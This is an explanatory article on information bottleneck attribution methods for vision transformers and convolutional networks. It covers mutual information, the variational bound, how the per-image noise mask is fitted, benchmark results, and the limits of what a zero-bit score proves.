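# Information bottleneck attribution for vision transformers: one layer or many

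## Attribution maps, vision transformers and mutual information

Information bottleneck attribution methods explain individual decisions of an image classifier, a neural network that assigns labels to pictures. They mix noise into the signal inside the network, region by region, and measure in bits how much of the signal the network needs to keep its answer. *Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) introduced the original version, Information Bottleneck Attribution (IBA), which puts the noise after one chosen layer, or processing step, of the network. In vision transformers, a widely used kind of classifier, the explanation changes with the layer, so *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting noise at several layers at once. This may recover evidence that a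 single layer misses, depending on what the bits measure and how a transformer moves information.

### What an attribution map claims

An attribution map gives each region of an input a score, meant to show how much that region mattered to one decision of a model. For a photograph that a classifier labels "locomotive", a map might have high scores on the engine and scores near zero on the sky. If the map is right, the classifier relied on the engine, and the sky made little difference. Schulz and colleagues use a locomotive to show why such maps are hard to check. If the map highlights the train tracks, the classifier may really rely on tracks, which tend to appear wherever trains do, or the map may be wrong. Nobody has an independent record of which pixels the network used to compare the map against. Researchers call a map faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model used, and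 a map can look sensible to a person without being faithful.

*Does Explainability Transfer* (2026) benchmarks 13 methods of computing attribution scores on vision transformers and convolutional networks, and sorts the methods into four families. Gradient-based methods take the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel; the simplest uses the derivative's absolute value as the pixel's score. Perturbation-based methods alter parts of the input and record how the class score changes. The third family starts from a layer's feature maps, and the fourth from a transformer's attention weights. Bottleneck methods are closest to the perturbation-based ones, but they make the alteration inside the network, and an optimiser chooses its strength at each position.

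Results from the wider field are a reason to interpret any heatmap with care. *Feature salience* (2026) compared models trained on data where a watermark was correlated with the label, balanced across labels, or absent. Every attribution method in the study gave the watermark about the same relative importance, around 2, in all three settings. This pattern probably reflects how much the watermark stood out visually, since its usefulness to the model cannot explain it.

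*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) provides a theoretical counterpart. It concerns methods that are complete, meaning the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output, and linear, meaning the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. For any score and any local behaviour in a feature, there is a model that has that behaviour and receives that score. A model that responds steeply to the feature can therefore receive the same score as one that does not respond to it at all. The theorem does not apply to bottleneck scores, because they measure information and do not add up to the model's output. Bottleneck scores still depend on assumptions of their own, so the advice in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) to report a heatmap together with its assumptions is useful here too. For a bottleneck map, the list would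 include the layer, the kind of noise and the weight on the information penalty.

### One image through ViT-B/16

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT), which applies the transformer architecture from language processing to patches of an image instead of words. ViT-B/16 is the "Base" model with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and it has 86 million parameters.

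An image of 224 by 224 pixels divides into 14 rows of 14 patches, or 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a learned linear map turns into a vector of 768 numbers called a patch token. This vector represents the patch as it passes through the network. The model adds a learned position vector to each token because nothing else encodes the patch's position. It also puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence, bringing the total to 197 tokens. The class token starts out the same for every image.

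The tokens then pass through 12 blocks. Writing zₗ for the whole set of tokens after block l, each block does two things:

z′ₗ = MSA(LN(zₗ₋₁)) + zₗ₋₁

zₗ = MLP(LN(z′ₗ)) + z′ₗ

LN is layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector. MSA is multi-head self-attention. MLP is the feed-forward step, a small two-layer network that widens each token's vector from 768 to 3,072 numbers and narrows it again. The terms after the plus signs are the skip connections, which add the unchanged input vector to each step's output. After block 12, a final linear layer computes the class scores from the class token alone.

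Only the attention step moves information between tokens. Normalisation and the feed-forward step process each token separately, using the same weights for all of them. Without attention, the 196 patch tokens could not affect one another or the class token, so the class token would produce the same label for every picture.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes what attention heads do in language transformers, and the attention step has the same form in vision transformers. ViT-B/16 has 12 heads per block. For each receiving token i, a head computes a positive weight Aᵢⱼ for every token j, and these weights sum to one. The head then adds Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W xⱼ to token i, where xⱼ is the vector of token j and W is a fixed matrix. The weights A determine which tokens information moves from and to, and W determines which part of it moves. Whatever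 a head adds to a token stays there unless a later step removes it.

A patch token keeps its place in the sequence while its contents change. In a convolutional network, every layer is local. In a ViT, as Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out, the feed-forward steps are local but the attention steps are global, so from the first block onwards a token can hold information from any part of the image. The usual way to turn token scores into a picture is to drop the class token, arrange the other 196 in a 14 by 14 grid and interpolate to the size of the image. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes this procedure for ViT-B/16. It assumes that token 57 still represents patch 57, which is true by construction at the input. Ten blocks later, the skip connections make this assumption more reasonable but do not guarantee it.

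A patch can affect the label only if some attention step carries its contents into the class token, directly or through other patch tokens. What the patch tokens contain after the last attention step never reaches the classifier.

### Measuring information

*Divergence, Entropy, Information* (Chodrow, 2017) uses a pack of cards with four equally likely suits to define the quantities that bottleneck methods rely on. These quantities are in bits if the logarithms are base 2 and in nats if they are natural logarithms. One bit is about 0.69 nats.

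Entropy measures uncertainty about a random variable X:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

For the suit of a card this comes to log 4, or 2 bits. Now someone reveals the colour. Two suits remain, so the remaining uncertainty, written H(X|Y), is 1 bit. Mutual information is the reduction:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

The colour carries 2 − 1 = 1 bit of information about the suit. The card's face value carries none, since a seven is equally likely to be any suit.

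The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two probability distributions p and q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how badly a distribution q describes draws from a distribution p. If a player expects four equally likely suits and the pack holds only red cards, the divergence is 1 bit. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the distributions are the same. It is not symmetric. If the player expects only red cards and the pack is full, the divergence is infinite, because the player gave black cards zero probability.

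Mutual information is also an average of KL divergences. For the cards, it is the divergence of the distribution over suits given the colour from the distribution over suits without it, averaged over the colours. The divergence is 1 bit for both red and black, so the average is the same 1 bit as before. Bottleneck methods compute information in this form.

Noise lowers the mutual information quickly. Suppose the person announcing the colour first tosses a coin, then tells the truth on heads and names a random colour on tails. The announcement is now right three times in four but carries only 0.19 bits about the suit, so replacing the signal with noise half the time has destroyed about four fifths of the information.

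This also illustrates the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. If X, Y and Z form a chain X → Y → Z, in which Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

The proof splits the information that Y and Z together carry about X in two ways, as I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z) and as I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y). The chain condition makes the last term zero, and I(X;Y|Z) cannot be negative, so I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). The inequality can fail without the chain condition. If the announcer, who should know only the colour, peeks at the card, the announcement can depend on the suit directly and carry up to 2 bits.

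Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, write the layers of a feed-forward network as such a chain, so information about the input cannot increase with depth. In a ViT, the chain condition holds for the full set of 197 tokens because each block computes its output only from the previous block's output. It fails for a single token such as the class token, which starts with zero bits about the image because it is the same for every image, then gains information through attention.

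However, the same tutorial explains that in a network without noise, the mutual information between input and layer is usually useless as a measure. For a broad class of activation functions and almost all weights, it is infinite when the inputs are continuous. When the inputs are a finite set of n equally likely images, it is typically log n at every layer, whatever the network has learned. This is because tiny variations in a layer's values are enough to identify the input exactly, even if no later layer uses them. Noise masks those variations and gives the mutual information a finite value that depends on how strong the signal is. A bottleneck method therefore has to add noise to get a useful measurement, and the bits it reports apply to the noisy network.

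### The information bottleneck

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, wanted a definition of relevant information. A recording of speech can shrink enormously if only the words matter, since a transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave. But a transcript is a poor summary for someone trying to identify the speaker. The older theory of lossy compression required the user to specify in advance how much each kind of error costs, and for speech nobody knows the right costs. Tishby and colleagues replaced the costs with a second variable Y, such as the words or the speaker's name, and defined relevance as information about Y. The best summary Z of a signal X is then the one that minimises

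I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y)

where the summary has access to X only, never to Y directly. At β = 0 the best summary throws everything away, and as β grows it becomes more and more detailed.

Later work on neural networks mostly uses the objective the other way round:

max I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z)

The trade-off is the same, but β now multiplies the other term, a change that *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) traces to the deep variational version described next. In this later form, β is the penalty on each bit of information kept from the input, so a large β means strong compression, whereas in the 1999 formula it meant weak compression. All the attribution methods that follow use the later form.

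Both mutual information terms are hard to compute for images. Exact methods existed only for small discrete problems and Gaussian variables, so Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) used two variational bounds instead in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*. A variational bound is a computable quantity that provably lies above or below one that cannot be computed. Here, each bound comes from replacing an unknown distribution with a simple one. Their encoder network turns each input x into a Gaussian distribution p(z|x), and a decoder predicts the label from a sample z.

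For the first term, the unknown is p(y|z), the true probability of a label given the noisy code. Let the decoder's prediction q(y|z) stand in for it. Because KL divergence is never negative,

I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) + E[log q(y|z)]

where E is the average over the data and the noise. H(Y), the entropy of the labels, is a constant. Raising the bound therefore means raising the log-probability of the correct label, which is the same as lowering cross-entropy, the ordinary training loss of a classifier.

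For the second term the unknown is p(z), the distribution of codes over all inputs together. A simple distribution r(z), in their experiments a standard Gaussian, takes its place:

I(X;Z) = E[D(p(z|x)‖r(z))] − D(p(z)‖r(z)) ≤ E[D(p(z|x)‖r(z))]

The computable average on the right is too high by exactly D(p(z)‖r(z)), the mismatch between the true distribution of codes and the stand-in. Tishby and colleagues had already stated as a lemma that, of all possible stand-ins, the true p(z) gives the smallest average.

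The card example shows how large the excess can be. Suppose the noisy announcer says "red" half the time, but an observer wrongly assumes three quarters. The divergence from that assumption is 0.79 bits for black cards and 0 for red cards, so the average is 0.40 bits, against a true value of 0.19. The bound holds for the average, with an excess of 0.21 bits, but not for each card. Red cards score zero even though the announcement carries information about them. This matters when a method computes scores for one image at a time.

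Together the bounds give a loss that a computer can minimise, averaged over the training examples:

E[−log q(y|z)] + β D(p(z|x)‖r(z))

The first part penalizes wrong predictions, and the second penalizes information. To make the noise compatible with gradient-based training, the encoder outputs a mean and a spread, and the code is the mean plus the spread times a random draw. The random draw then does not depend on the quantities that training adjusts.

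Alemi and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. With β at 0.001, the error was 1.13%, against 1.38% for the same kind of network without a bottleneck. The best results came when the upper bound on I(X;Z) was between 10 and 100 bits per image. The error rose sharply once β passed about 0.01, where the bottleneck let through less than the 3.3 bits (log₂ 10) needed to tell ten digits apart.

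That network learned its task with the bottleneck already in place. An existing classifier has to be explained without retraining, because retraining would produce a different classifier. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) also distinguishes methods that train a network with bottlenecks from methods, such as IBA, that insert them into a trained one. IBA leaves the classifier's weights unchanged and, in its main version, fits only the amount of noise at each position, separately for each image.

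## How a noise bottleneck at one layer produces a map

IBA takes a trained classifier, one image and one layer. The layer's output on that image is R, and each number in R is a feature. Schulz and colleagues ran many of their tests on VGG-16, a convolutional network with 16 layers of weights. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the layer they chose has 512 channels on a 28 by 28 grid, or 401,408 features. In ViT-B/16, the patch tokens hold 196 × 768 = 150,528 features after any block. IBA fits a number λ between 0 and 1 for each feature to set how much of its signal survives, and these numbers form the damping mask. The map shows how much information the surviving signal carries at each position.

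### Mixing signal with noise

The method needs a baseline for each feature, so it first runs the network on many other images and records every feature's mean μ and standard deviation σ. The IBA library's documentation recommends about 10,000 images. The library also sets a minimum standard deviation of 0.01, because tiny deviations in a nearly constant feature would otherwise look enormous. The estimates depend only on the network and the layer, so the method can reuse them for every later map.

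The bottleneck then replaces R with

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε

where ε is random noise from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. At λ = 1 the feature passes unchanged. At λ = 0 the next layer receives only noise, and nothing about this image gets through at that feature.

Only adding noise to R would also destroy information, but it would make the values larger than those the later layers received in training. Damping the signal as the noise grows avoids this. Even a fully blocked feature then takes values of ordinary size, whereas setting it to zero could give it a very unusual value.

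The match is only partial, because at λ = 0.5 signal and noise each contribute a quarter of the usual variance, which leaves Z with half the variance of R. Schulz and colleagues also note that the mask and the signal both depend on the image, which can shift the mean and variance of Z further. The method draws noise separately for each feature, but neighbouring features in a real image tend to vary together. A fully blocked region can therefore have ordinary values everywhere and still form a pattern that no photograph would produce.

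### What each feature costs

To compress the signal, IBA needs a measure of how much information gets through. The natural choice is the mutual information between the layer's output and its noisy version, an average of KL divergences over images:

I(R;Z) = E[D(P(Z|R)‖P(Z))]

P(Z|R) is Gaussian, because once R is known, the only randomness in Z comes from the noise. P(Z), the distribution of Z across all images, has no formula.

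IBA therefore uses the variational bound of Alemi and colleagues, with a stand-in Q(Z) that treats every feature as an independent Gaussian with the recorded μ and σ. Multiplying and dividing by q(z) inside the logarithm splits I(R;Z) into E[D(P(Z|R)‖Q(Z))] minus the mismatch D(P(Z)‖Q(Z)), and dropping the mismatch leaves the upper bound:

I(R;Z) ≤ E[D(P(Z|R)‖Q(Z))]

Schulz and colleagues defend the Gaussian shape by arguing that activations after linear and convolutional layers tend to look Gaussian. They concede that the features are not independent, which makes the bound too high. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, add that the overestimate is larger at layers closer to the input.

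Since the noise and the stand-in both treat features separately, the total divergence is a sum with one term per feature. For each term there is an exact formula, which Zhang and colleagues derive in a more general form. The KL divergence between a Gaussian with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁ and another with μ₂ and σ₂ is

ln(σ₂/σ₁) + [σ₁² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²]/(2σ₂²) − ½

Given R, the mixture Z has mean λR + (1 − λ)μ and standard deviation (1 − λ)σ. The stand-in has mean μ and standard deviation σ. The two means differ by λ(R − μ). Writing r = (R − μ)/σ for the standardised activation, which counts how many standard deviations the feature is from its usual value, the cost of one feature in nats is

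−ln(1 − λ) + ½[(1 − λ)² + λ²r²] − ½

When λ = 0.5, signal and noise are mixed in equal parts. A feature two standard deviations above its mean has r = 2, so its KL divergence is 0.69 + ½(0.25 + 1) − 0.5 = 0.82 nats, or about 1.2 bits. At the mean, r = 0 and the divergence is 0.69 + 0.125 − 0.5 = 0.32 nats.

The second result shows that even an average activation carries information about the image, because it rules out high and low values. When r = 0, Z and the stand-in have the same centre, but Z has only half the spread, and the KL divergence counts this narrowing as information. The divergence for an average feature is zero only when λ = 0 and noise has replaced the feature completely.

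| λ | r = 0 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 1.81 | 2.21 | 3.43 |
| 0.9933 | 4.51 | 5.00 | 6.48 |

*Cost of one feature in nats, from the formula above.*

The scores rise without limit as λ approaches 1, because a noiseless copy of a continuous value carries infinite information. They also differ along each row, so two features with the same mask value can receive different scores, and the more unusual activation always gets the higher one. An IBA attribution map shows these scores rather than the mask values.

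The bound can be loose even for a single feature. Suppose the activations are Gaussian and λ is 0.5 for every image. Then Z has variance 0.5σ², of which 0.25σ² is noise, and the mutual information is ½ ln(0.5/0.25) = 0.35 nats. The bound is 0.44 nats, more than a quarter too high. The whole excess comes from the stand-in distribution's variance, which is twice that of Z.

### Fitting the mask to one image

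The main version of the method, the Per-Sample Bottleneck, fits a new mask for each image by minimising

L = cross-entropy + β × (sum of the costs of all features)

The cross-entropy is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the class under study when it works from Z instead of R. The user can choose any class. Alemi and colleagues' lower bound justifies cross-entropy as a substitute for the information that Z carries about the label. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a small neighbourhood around one input, the mask with the lowest cross-entropy also maximises that information.

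The two parts of the loss differ greatly in size. At the start of the fit, the information term averages about 5 nats per feature, or around two million nats over the whole VGG-16 layer, while the cross-entropy of a confident prediction is below 1. Schulz and colleagues therefore express β as a multiple of 1/k, where k is the number of features. Their preferred value, 10/k, gives the per-feature average a weight of 10. The code library's default of β = 10 refers to this weight.

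The optimiser doesn't adjust λ directly. It adjusts an unrestricted number α for each feature, and the sigmoid function turns α into λ:

λ = 1/(1 + e^(−α))

This keeps λ strictly between 0 and 1, so the penalty stays finite. Every α starts at 5, which makes λ about 0.993, so the network initially behaves almost as if it had no bottleneck.

Each step of the fit runs ten copies of the image through the network, each with its own random noise, and averages the loss. The Adam optimiser, a standard variant of gradient descent, then updates every α. The penalty pushes every α down, and the cross-entropy counteracts this wherever more noise would lower the probability of the chosen class. The fit ends after ten steps, or 100 noisy copies in total.

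Ten steps can be enough to fit hundreds of thousands of values because Adam rescales gradients so that a value pushed steadily in one direction moves by roughly the learning rate at each step. With a learning rate of 1, α for a feature the network doesn't need falls from 5 to around −5, where λ is about 0.007 and almost only noise remains. The starting value, learning rate and number of steps therefore have to be chosen together.

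β decides where the fit settles. Schulz and colleagues measured this on ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers of weights and skip connections. The average cost per feature fell from 0.248 at β = 1/k to 0.098 at 10/k and 0.019 at 100/k. The absolute figures are uncertain, because the same table puts the average before fitting at 2.5, half of what the formula gives, but the trend is clear. From 1000/k upwards the bottleneck discarded everything and the map was uniform.

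More surprisingly, masks fitted at β = 10/k raised ResNet-50's accuracy in the same comparison from 76.0% to 98.4%. Accuracy collapsed only at 100/k, to 42.7%. The fit had access to each image's correct label, so it could remove signal that favoured other classes, which Schulz and colleagues call negative evidence. The loss rewards a high probability for the chosen class, whether or not the original network gave it one. For a misclassified image, a map fitted to the correct label therefore shows what could support that label, not what led the network to the wrong one. To explain the network's actual decision, the user has to fit the map to the predicted class.

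### From the mask to a picture

Once the mask is fitted, the method computes how much information each feature passes through the bottleneck and sums these values over all channels at the same position. In the VGG-16 layer, this reduces 401,408 values to a 28 by 28 grid. Dividing by ln 2 converts nats into bits, and bilinear interpolation enlarges the grid to the size of the image. In one of Schulz and colleagues' examples, a photograph of monkeys in a tree, the faces reach 3 bits per pixel and the tree is close to zero. They take a score of zero to guarantee that the network can classify the image without that region, but this guarantee holds only under certain conditions.

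For ViT-B/16, the sum runs over the 768 numbers in each patch token, and the totals form a 14 by 14 grid. In a convolutional network the grid shrinks with depth, so a late layer gives a blurry map, and Schulz and colleagues chose middle layers partly for this reason. In ViT-B/16 the grid is the same size after every block, so its size doesn't help in choosing a layer.

Convolutional networks need one more step. Some of their operations skip positions: a convolution with a stride of 2, for example, moves two positions at a time. The fit can exploit this by keeping the positions that later layers sample most and filling the others with noise. When Schulz and colleagues placed the bottleneck early in ResNet-50, the unsmoothed map developed a regular grid that had nothing to do with the picture. Their remedy is to blur the mask during the fit:

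λ = blur(sigmoid(α))

The blur is a Gaussian kernel, with a standard deviation of 1 grid position in the main tests. It makes neighbouring positions share their mask values, so the map no longer concentrates on isolated points. Blurring the finished map would also hide the grid, but it would not average the gradients of neighbouring positions, as smoothing during the fit does. A standard ViT skips no positions after cutting the image into patches, so this reason for smoothing does not apply there. Even with smoothing, two runs on the same image can produce slightly different maps because the noise is random.

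### Predicting the mask instead of fitting it

Schulz and colleagues built a second version, the Readout Bottleneck, in which a small neural network predicts the mask. They trained this network once, on the training images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network minimises the same loss as the Per-Sample version.

To explain a new image, the method first runs the classifier on it without noise and collects feature maps from several depths. For ResNet-50, these come from the ends of four successive groups of layers and from the final classification layer. The method resizes the maps to a common grid and stacks them. Three convolutional layers that process one position at a time then convert the stack into values of λ. Finally, the method runs the classifier on the image again with the bottleneck in place.

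The Readout version uses several layers to choose the mask, so evidence from a late layer can affect how much noise a position receives. But it inserts noise and measures information at only one layer, which makes it a single-layer method in the sense that matters for CoIBA.

The Readout version is faster because its trained mask predictor needs no fitting for each image, but the predictor has to produce the mask without the label. At β = 10/k, ResNet-50's accuracy was 66.0% with predicted masks, compared with 76.0% for the unmodified network and 98.4% with fitted masks. Schulz and colleagues recommend the Per-Sample version, which scored better in their tests and requires only the means and standard deviations of the features. In later work, "IBA" usually refers to this version.

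### The 2020 tests on convolutional networks

Before IBA was applied to vision transformers, Schulz and colleagues compared it with ten baselines on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. These tests established IBA's reputation, but on networks where the grid at each layer lines up with the image by design.

The degradation test cuts an image into square tiles, ranks them by their total score in the map, and replaces them one by one with a constant colour. It does this twice, starting once with the highest-scored tiles and once with the lowest. If the map is good, the class probability should fall quickly in the first run and stay high for a long time in the second. The test rescales the probabilities so that 1 is normal performance and 0 is a fully degraded image. Its score is the area between the two probability curves, which is zero for a random ranking.

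The bounding-box test uses rectangles that people drew around the labelled objects in ImageNet. If a box contains n pixels, the test score is the share of the map's n highest-scored pixels that fall inside it. Schulz and colleagues ran this test on 11,849 images whose boxes cover less than a third of the picture.

| Test | Random | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM | GuidedGrad-CAM | IBA Per-Sample, β = 1/k | IBA Per-Sample, β = 10/k | IBA Readout, β = 10/k |
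|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, degradation, 8×8 tiles | 0.000 | 0.485 | 0.536 | 0.565 | 0.573 | 0.572 | 0.536 |
| ResNet-50, degradation, 14×14 tiles | 0.000 | 0.502 | 0.541 | 0.577 | 0.573 | 0.571 | 0.536 |
| VGG-16, degradation, 8×8 tiles | 0.000 | 0.438 | 0.510 | 0.555 | 0.581 | 0.582 | 0.490 |
| VGG-16, degradation, 14×14 tiles | 0.000 | 0.455 | 0.517 | 0.576 | 0.583 | 0.585 | 0.536 |
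| ResNet-50, box | 0.167 | 0.439 | 0.465 | 0.468 | 0.606 | 0.620 | 0.484 |
| VGG-16, box | 0.167 | 0.399 | 0.399 | 0.419 | 0.566 | 0.593 | 0.437 |

*Selected results from Schulz and colleagues. Higher is better.*

The Per-Sample version had the best score in five of the six rows. In the sixth, ResNet-50 with tiles of 14 by 14 pixels, GuidedGrad-CAM scored highest, by 0.577 to 0.573. Grad-CAM weights the last convolutional feature maps by their gradients, which gives a coarse map. GuidedGrad-CAM combines this map with Guided Backpropagation, a modified gradient that brings out fine detail.

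The degradation results are close, and the comparison favoured IBA. Schulz and colleagues searched for the IBA settings that maximised the degradation score, while the baselines ran with their inventors' recommended settings. That difference could easily account for a lead of 0.007 or 0.009.

The margins in the bounding-box test are much larger. IBA beat the best baseline by 0.152 on both networks. On VGG-16, that baseline was a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score backwards through the network by special rules. The search had also maximised a different score from this one. However, the test assumes that the network relies on the object itself, so a faithful map would score badly if the network recognised locomotives by their tracks.

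A third test masked random sets of tiles and measured how well the total score inside the mask predicted the fall in the class score. IBA at β = 10/k did best on both networks once the masks covered more than about 2,000 pixels. Below that, occlusion with tiles of the same size did best, as expected, because it scores a tile by removing it and recording the change, which is almost exactly what the test measures.

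Schulz and colleagues also replaced the networks' learned weights with random ones, starting from the last layer, to see whether the maps changed. A map that stays the same can't depend on what the network has learned. Randomising only the last layer lowered the structural similarity between IBA's old and new maps by about 0.4, on a scale where identical images score 1. Guided Backpropagation and LRP gave similar maps even with much of the network randomised. So the one method that beat IBA on degradation has a component that responds weakly to the network's learned weights.

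### Carrying the method over to transformers

*Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to apply IBA to a transformer. It used BERT, a language model with 12 blocks that reads text as a sequence of tokens, mostly words and parts of words. The method hardly changed. The paper kept the starting value of 5, the ten steps and the ten noisy copies, and summed the information estimates over the numbers in each token's vector to get one score per token. Its formula for the mask has no blur.

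They placed the bottleneck after block 9 for four of their five datasets and after block 10 for the fifth, a choice that affects the results. To test the scores, they deleted the highest-scoring 11% of tokens and measured how far the probability of the target class fell in the original model, without noise.

| Dataset | Random | LIME | Integrated gradients | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.090 | 0.229 |
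| MNLI matched | 0.106 | 0.244 | 0.226 | 0.374 |
| MNLI mismatched | 0.106 | 0.260 | 0.233 | 0.367 |
| AG News | 0.008 | 0.033 | 0.036 | 0.029 |
| RTE | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.043 | 0.059 |

*Fall in the probability of the target class after deleting the top 11% of tokens, from Jiang and colleagues. Larger is better.*

The IMDB task is to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The task in the two MNLI sets and RTE is to determine how two sentences are related, such as whether one follows from the other, and the AG News task is to identify the topic of a news item. LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered inputs. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

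On IMDB, deleting the tokens that IBA ranked highest lowered the probability by 23 percentage points, compared with 9 for integrated gradients. IBA also did best on both MNLI sets and on RTE, though RTE has only 277 test examples and all the drops there are small. On AG News it did worse than both other methods, but no method changed the probability by more than 4 points, perhaps because a news item usually has many words that indicate its topic.

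To fit in their graphics cards' memory, Jiang and colleagues limited LIME to 100 altered inputs and integrated gradients to ten steps along the path, so neither baseline was at full strength. These limits alone probably don't explain the large gap on IMDB, but the table is weak evidence of how well-tuned methods would rank.

Zhang and colleagues had less success with IBA when they put the bottleneck into a hidden layer of an LSTM, a language network that reads a text word by word and carries a running state forward. On a sample review, IBA gave every word a high score. They attribute this to the assumption that each hidden position still corresponds to the word at that position, which fails in an LSTM because each state accumulates information from earlier words. BERT also mixes its tokens, through attention, but its skip connections carry each token's own vector forward, which may be why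 the scores remained useful there.

*Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (Wang, Rudner and Wilson, 2023) applies the bottleneck to CLIP, a model that turns images and captions into vectors and places matching pairs close together. CLIP's image encoder can be a ViT. Because CLIP has no fixed list of classes, the loss replaces cross-entropy with a term that rewards cosine similarity between the caption's vector and the noisy image's vector. A second bottleneck does the same for the words of the caption.

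Wang and colleagues also simplified the stand-in distribution to a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every feature. If the noise has the same distribution, the information formula keeps its form, but the raw activation R replaces r. A feature that equals 3 for every image carries no information about any of them, yet at λ = 0.5 the formula assigns it 1.44 nats. With the mean that IBA records for each feature, r would be 0 and the formula would assign only 0.32 nats.

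The per-image fit is still in use. *TIB* (2026), which also explains CLIP, places the bottleneck at the ninth layer and runs ten Adam iterations for each image-caption pair, though on five copies and with a learning rate of 0.01. Hong and colleagues ran IBA as a baseline for ordinary ViT classifiers, with the bottleneck at the sixth layer and β = 10. A single map on ViT-B/16 took them 0.06 seconds on one graphics card, so fitting a separate mask at each of the 12 blocks would take less than a second.

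## What a low or high score proves

Schulz and colleagues guarantee that if a region scores zero bits in an IBA map, its information is not necessary for the network's prediction. The network can still reach the label when noise replaces everything in that region and the rest of the layer keeps whatever signal the fitted mask lets through. They concede that the network may still use such a region when it processes the original photograph without added noise. They give no matching guarantee for high scores. CoIBA extends the zero-bit guarantee to every layer it targets, so its conditions matter for multi-layer methods too.

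### When zero bits means unnecessary

IBA's estimate is an upper bound on the information that gets through, so if the estimate is zero, the true value is zero as well. The card example showed that a bound of this kind can hold on average and still be zero for a single case in which information gets through. That can't happen in IBA, because a feature's estimate is zero only at λ = 0, where noise replaces the feature completely.

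Scores in real maps come close to zero but never reach it, because the sigmoid keeps λ above zero. For small λ, the cost formula is approximately λ²(1 + r²/2) nats per feature. If the fit ends at α = −5 and the activations are of typical size, a patch token with 768 features still has a score of about 0.07 bits. That is negligible for one patch, but 150 such patches could together carry up to 11 bits, and 10 bits are enough to pick one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A trained classifier probably can't use a signal this faint.

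The network also has to make the same prediction with the noise added, and the loss doesn't ensure this. If β is high enough, the optimiser removes even the information needed to predict the label. This happened with the uniform maps at β = 1000/k, where the probability of the correct class fell to zero, so the maps proved nothing about any region. After each fit, the user therefore needs to check the class probability in the noisy network.

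More often the probability rises. Schulz and colleagues report that it usually ends close to 1 and take this as a sign that the mask removed only negative evidence. But a network that has become more confident, and sometimes changed its answer, no longer behaves quite like the one the user wanted to explain. A score near zero is also ambiguous, because the region may be irrelevant or may be evidence against the class. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, noise over the cat may raise the probability of "dog". The cat then scores near zero, as a patch of blank wall would, although it lowered the original network's confidence in "dog".

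*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) gives definitions that help to separate these claims. A minimal set of pixels is a sufficient explanation if the classifier still returns the original label when all other pixels are masked. It is a necessary explanation if masking only those pixels changes the label. Even when a set is sufficient, revealing more of the image can change the label. In one of the paper's examples, ResNet-50 returns "ladybug" for a whole photograph and for a small part of it, but adding at most 20 more pixels from the photograph to that part changes the label to "eft", a young newt.

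The experiments mask pixels, whereas IBA adds noise to hidden features, but the same caution applies. IBA's fit tests the low-scoring regions with noise in all of them at once. It does not test replacing only one region with noise and restoring the others, which could change the label in a network this irregular.

The guarantee also applies only to tokens at a given layer, while the user wants to know about regions of the image. Attention may have copied information from patch 57 into other tokens before the bottleneck, in which case adding noise to token 57 doesn't remove that information from the network. A score of zero shows that the network can do without that token at that layer, but any claim about the patch depends on how much the token still resembles it.

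### Two dogs, one label

Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, and either one alone is enough for the label "dog". Once the model has the signal from the left dog, the right dog raises the label's probability only slightly, but keeping its signal adds about as much to the information penalty. The optimiser may therefore replace the right dog with noise, which leaves it dark on the map while the left dog is bright.

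The guarantee holds for the dark dog, since the network still predicts the label without it. But the bright dog isn't necessary either, and both may have supported the label in the original network. If one run discards the left dog and another discards the right, the user can't combine the two maps to conclude that the network can do without both dogs at once.

Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that the fit may discard some of the evidence when an image contains several instances of an object. Whether it does depends partly on how the information penalty grows with λ. For example, if an image contains two dogs, each represented by a single feature two standard deviations above its mean, the penalty is 3.43 nats for keeping one at λ = 0.9 and dropping the other, but 1.64 nats (0.82 each) for keeping both at λ = 0.5. The loss is lower with both kept if two faint dogs are enough for the network,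 but it may be lower with one dropped if the network needs one clear dog.

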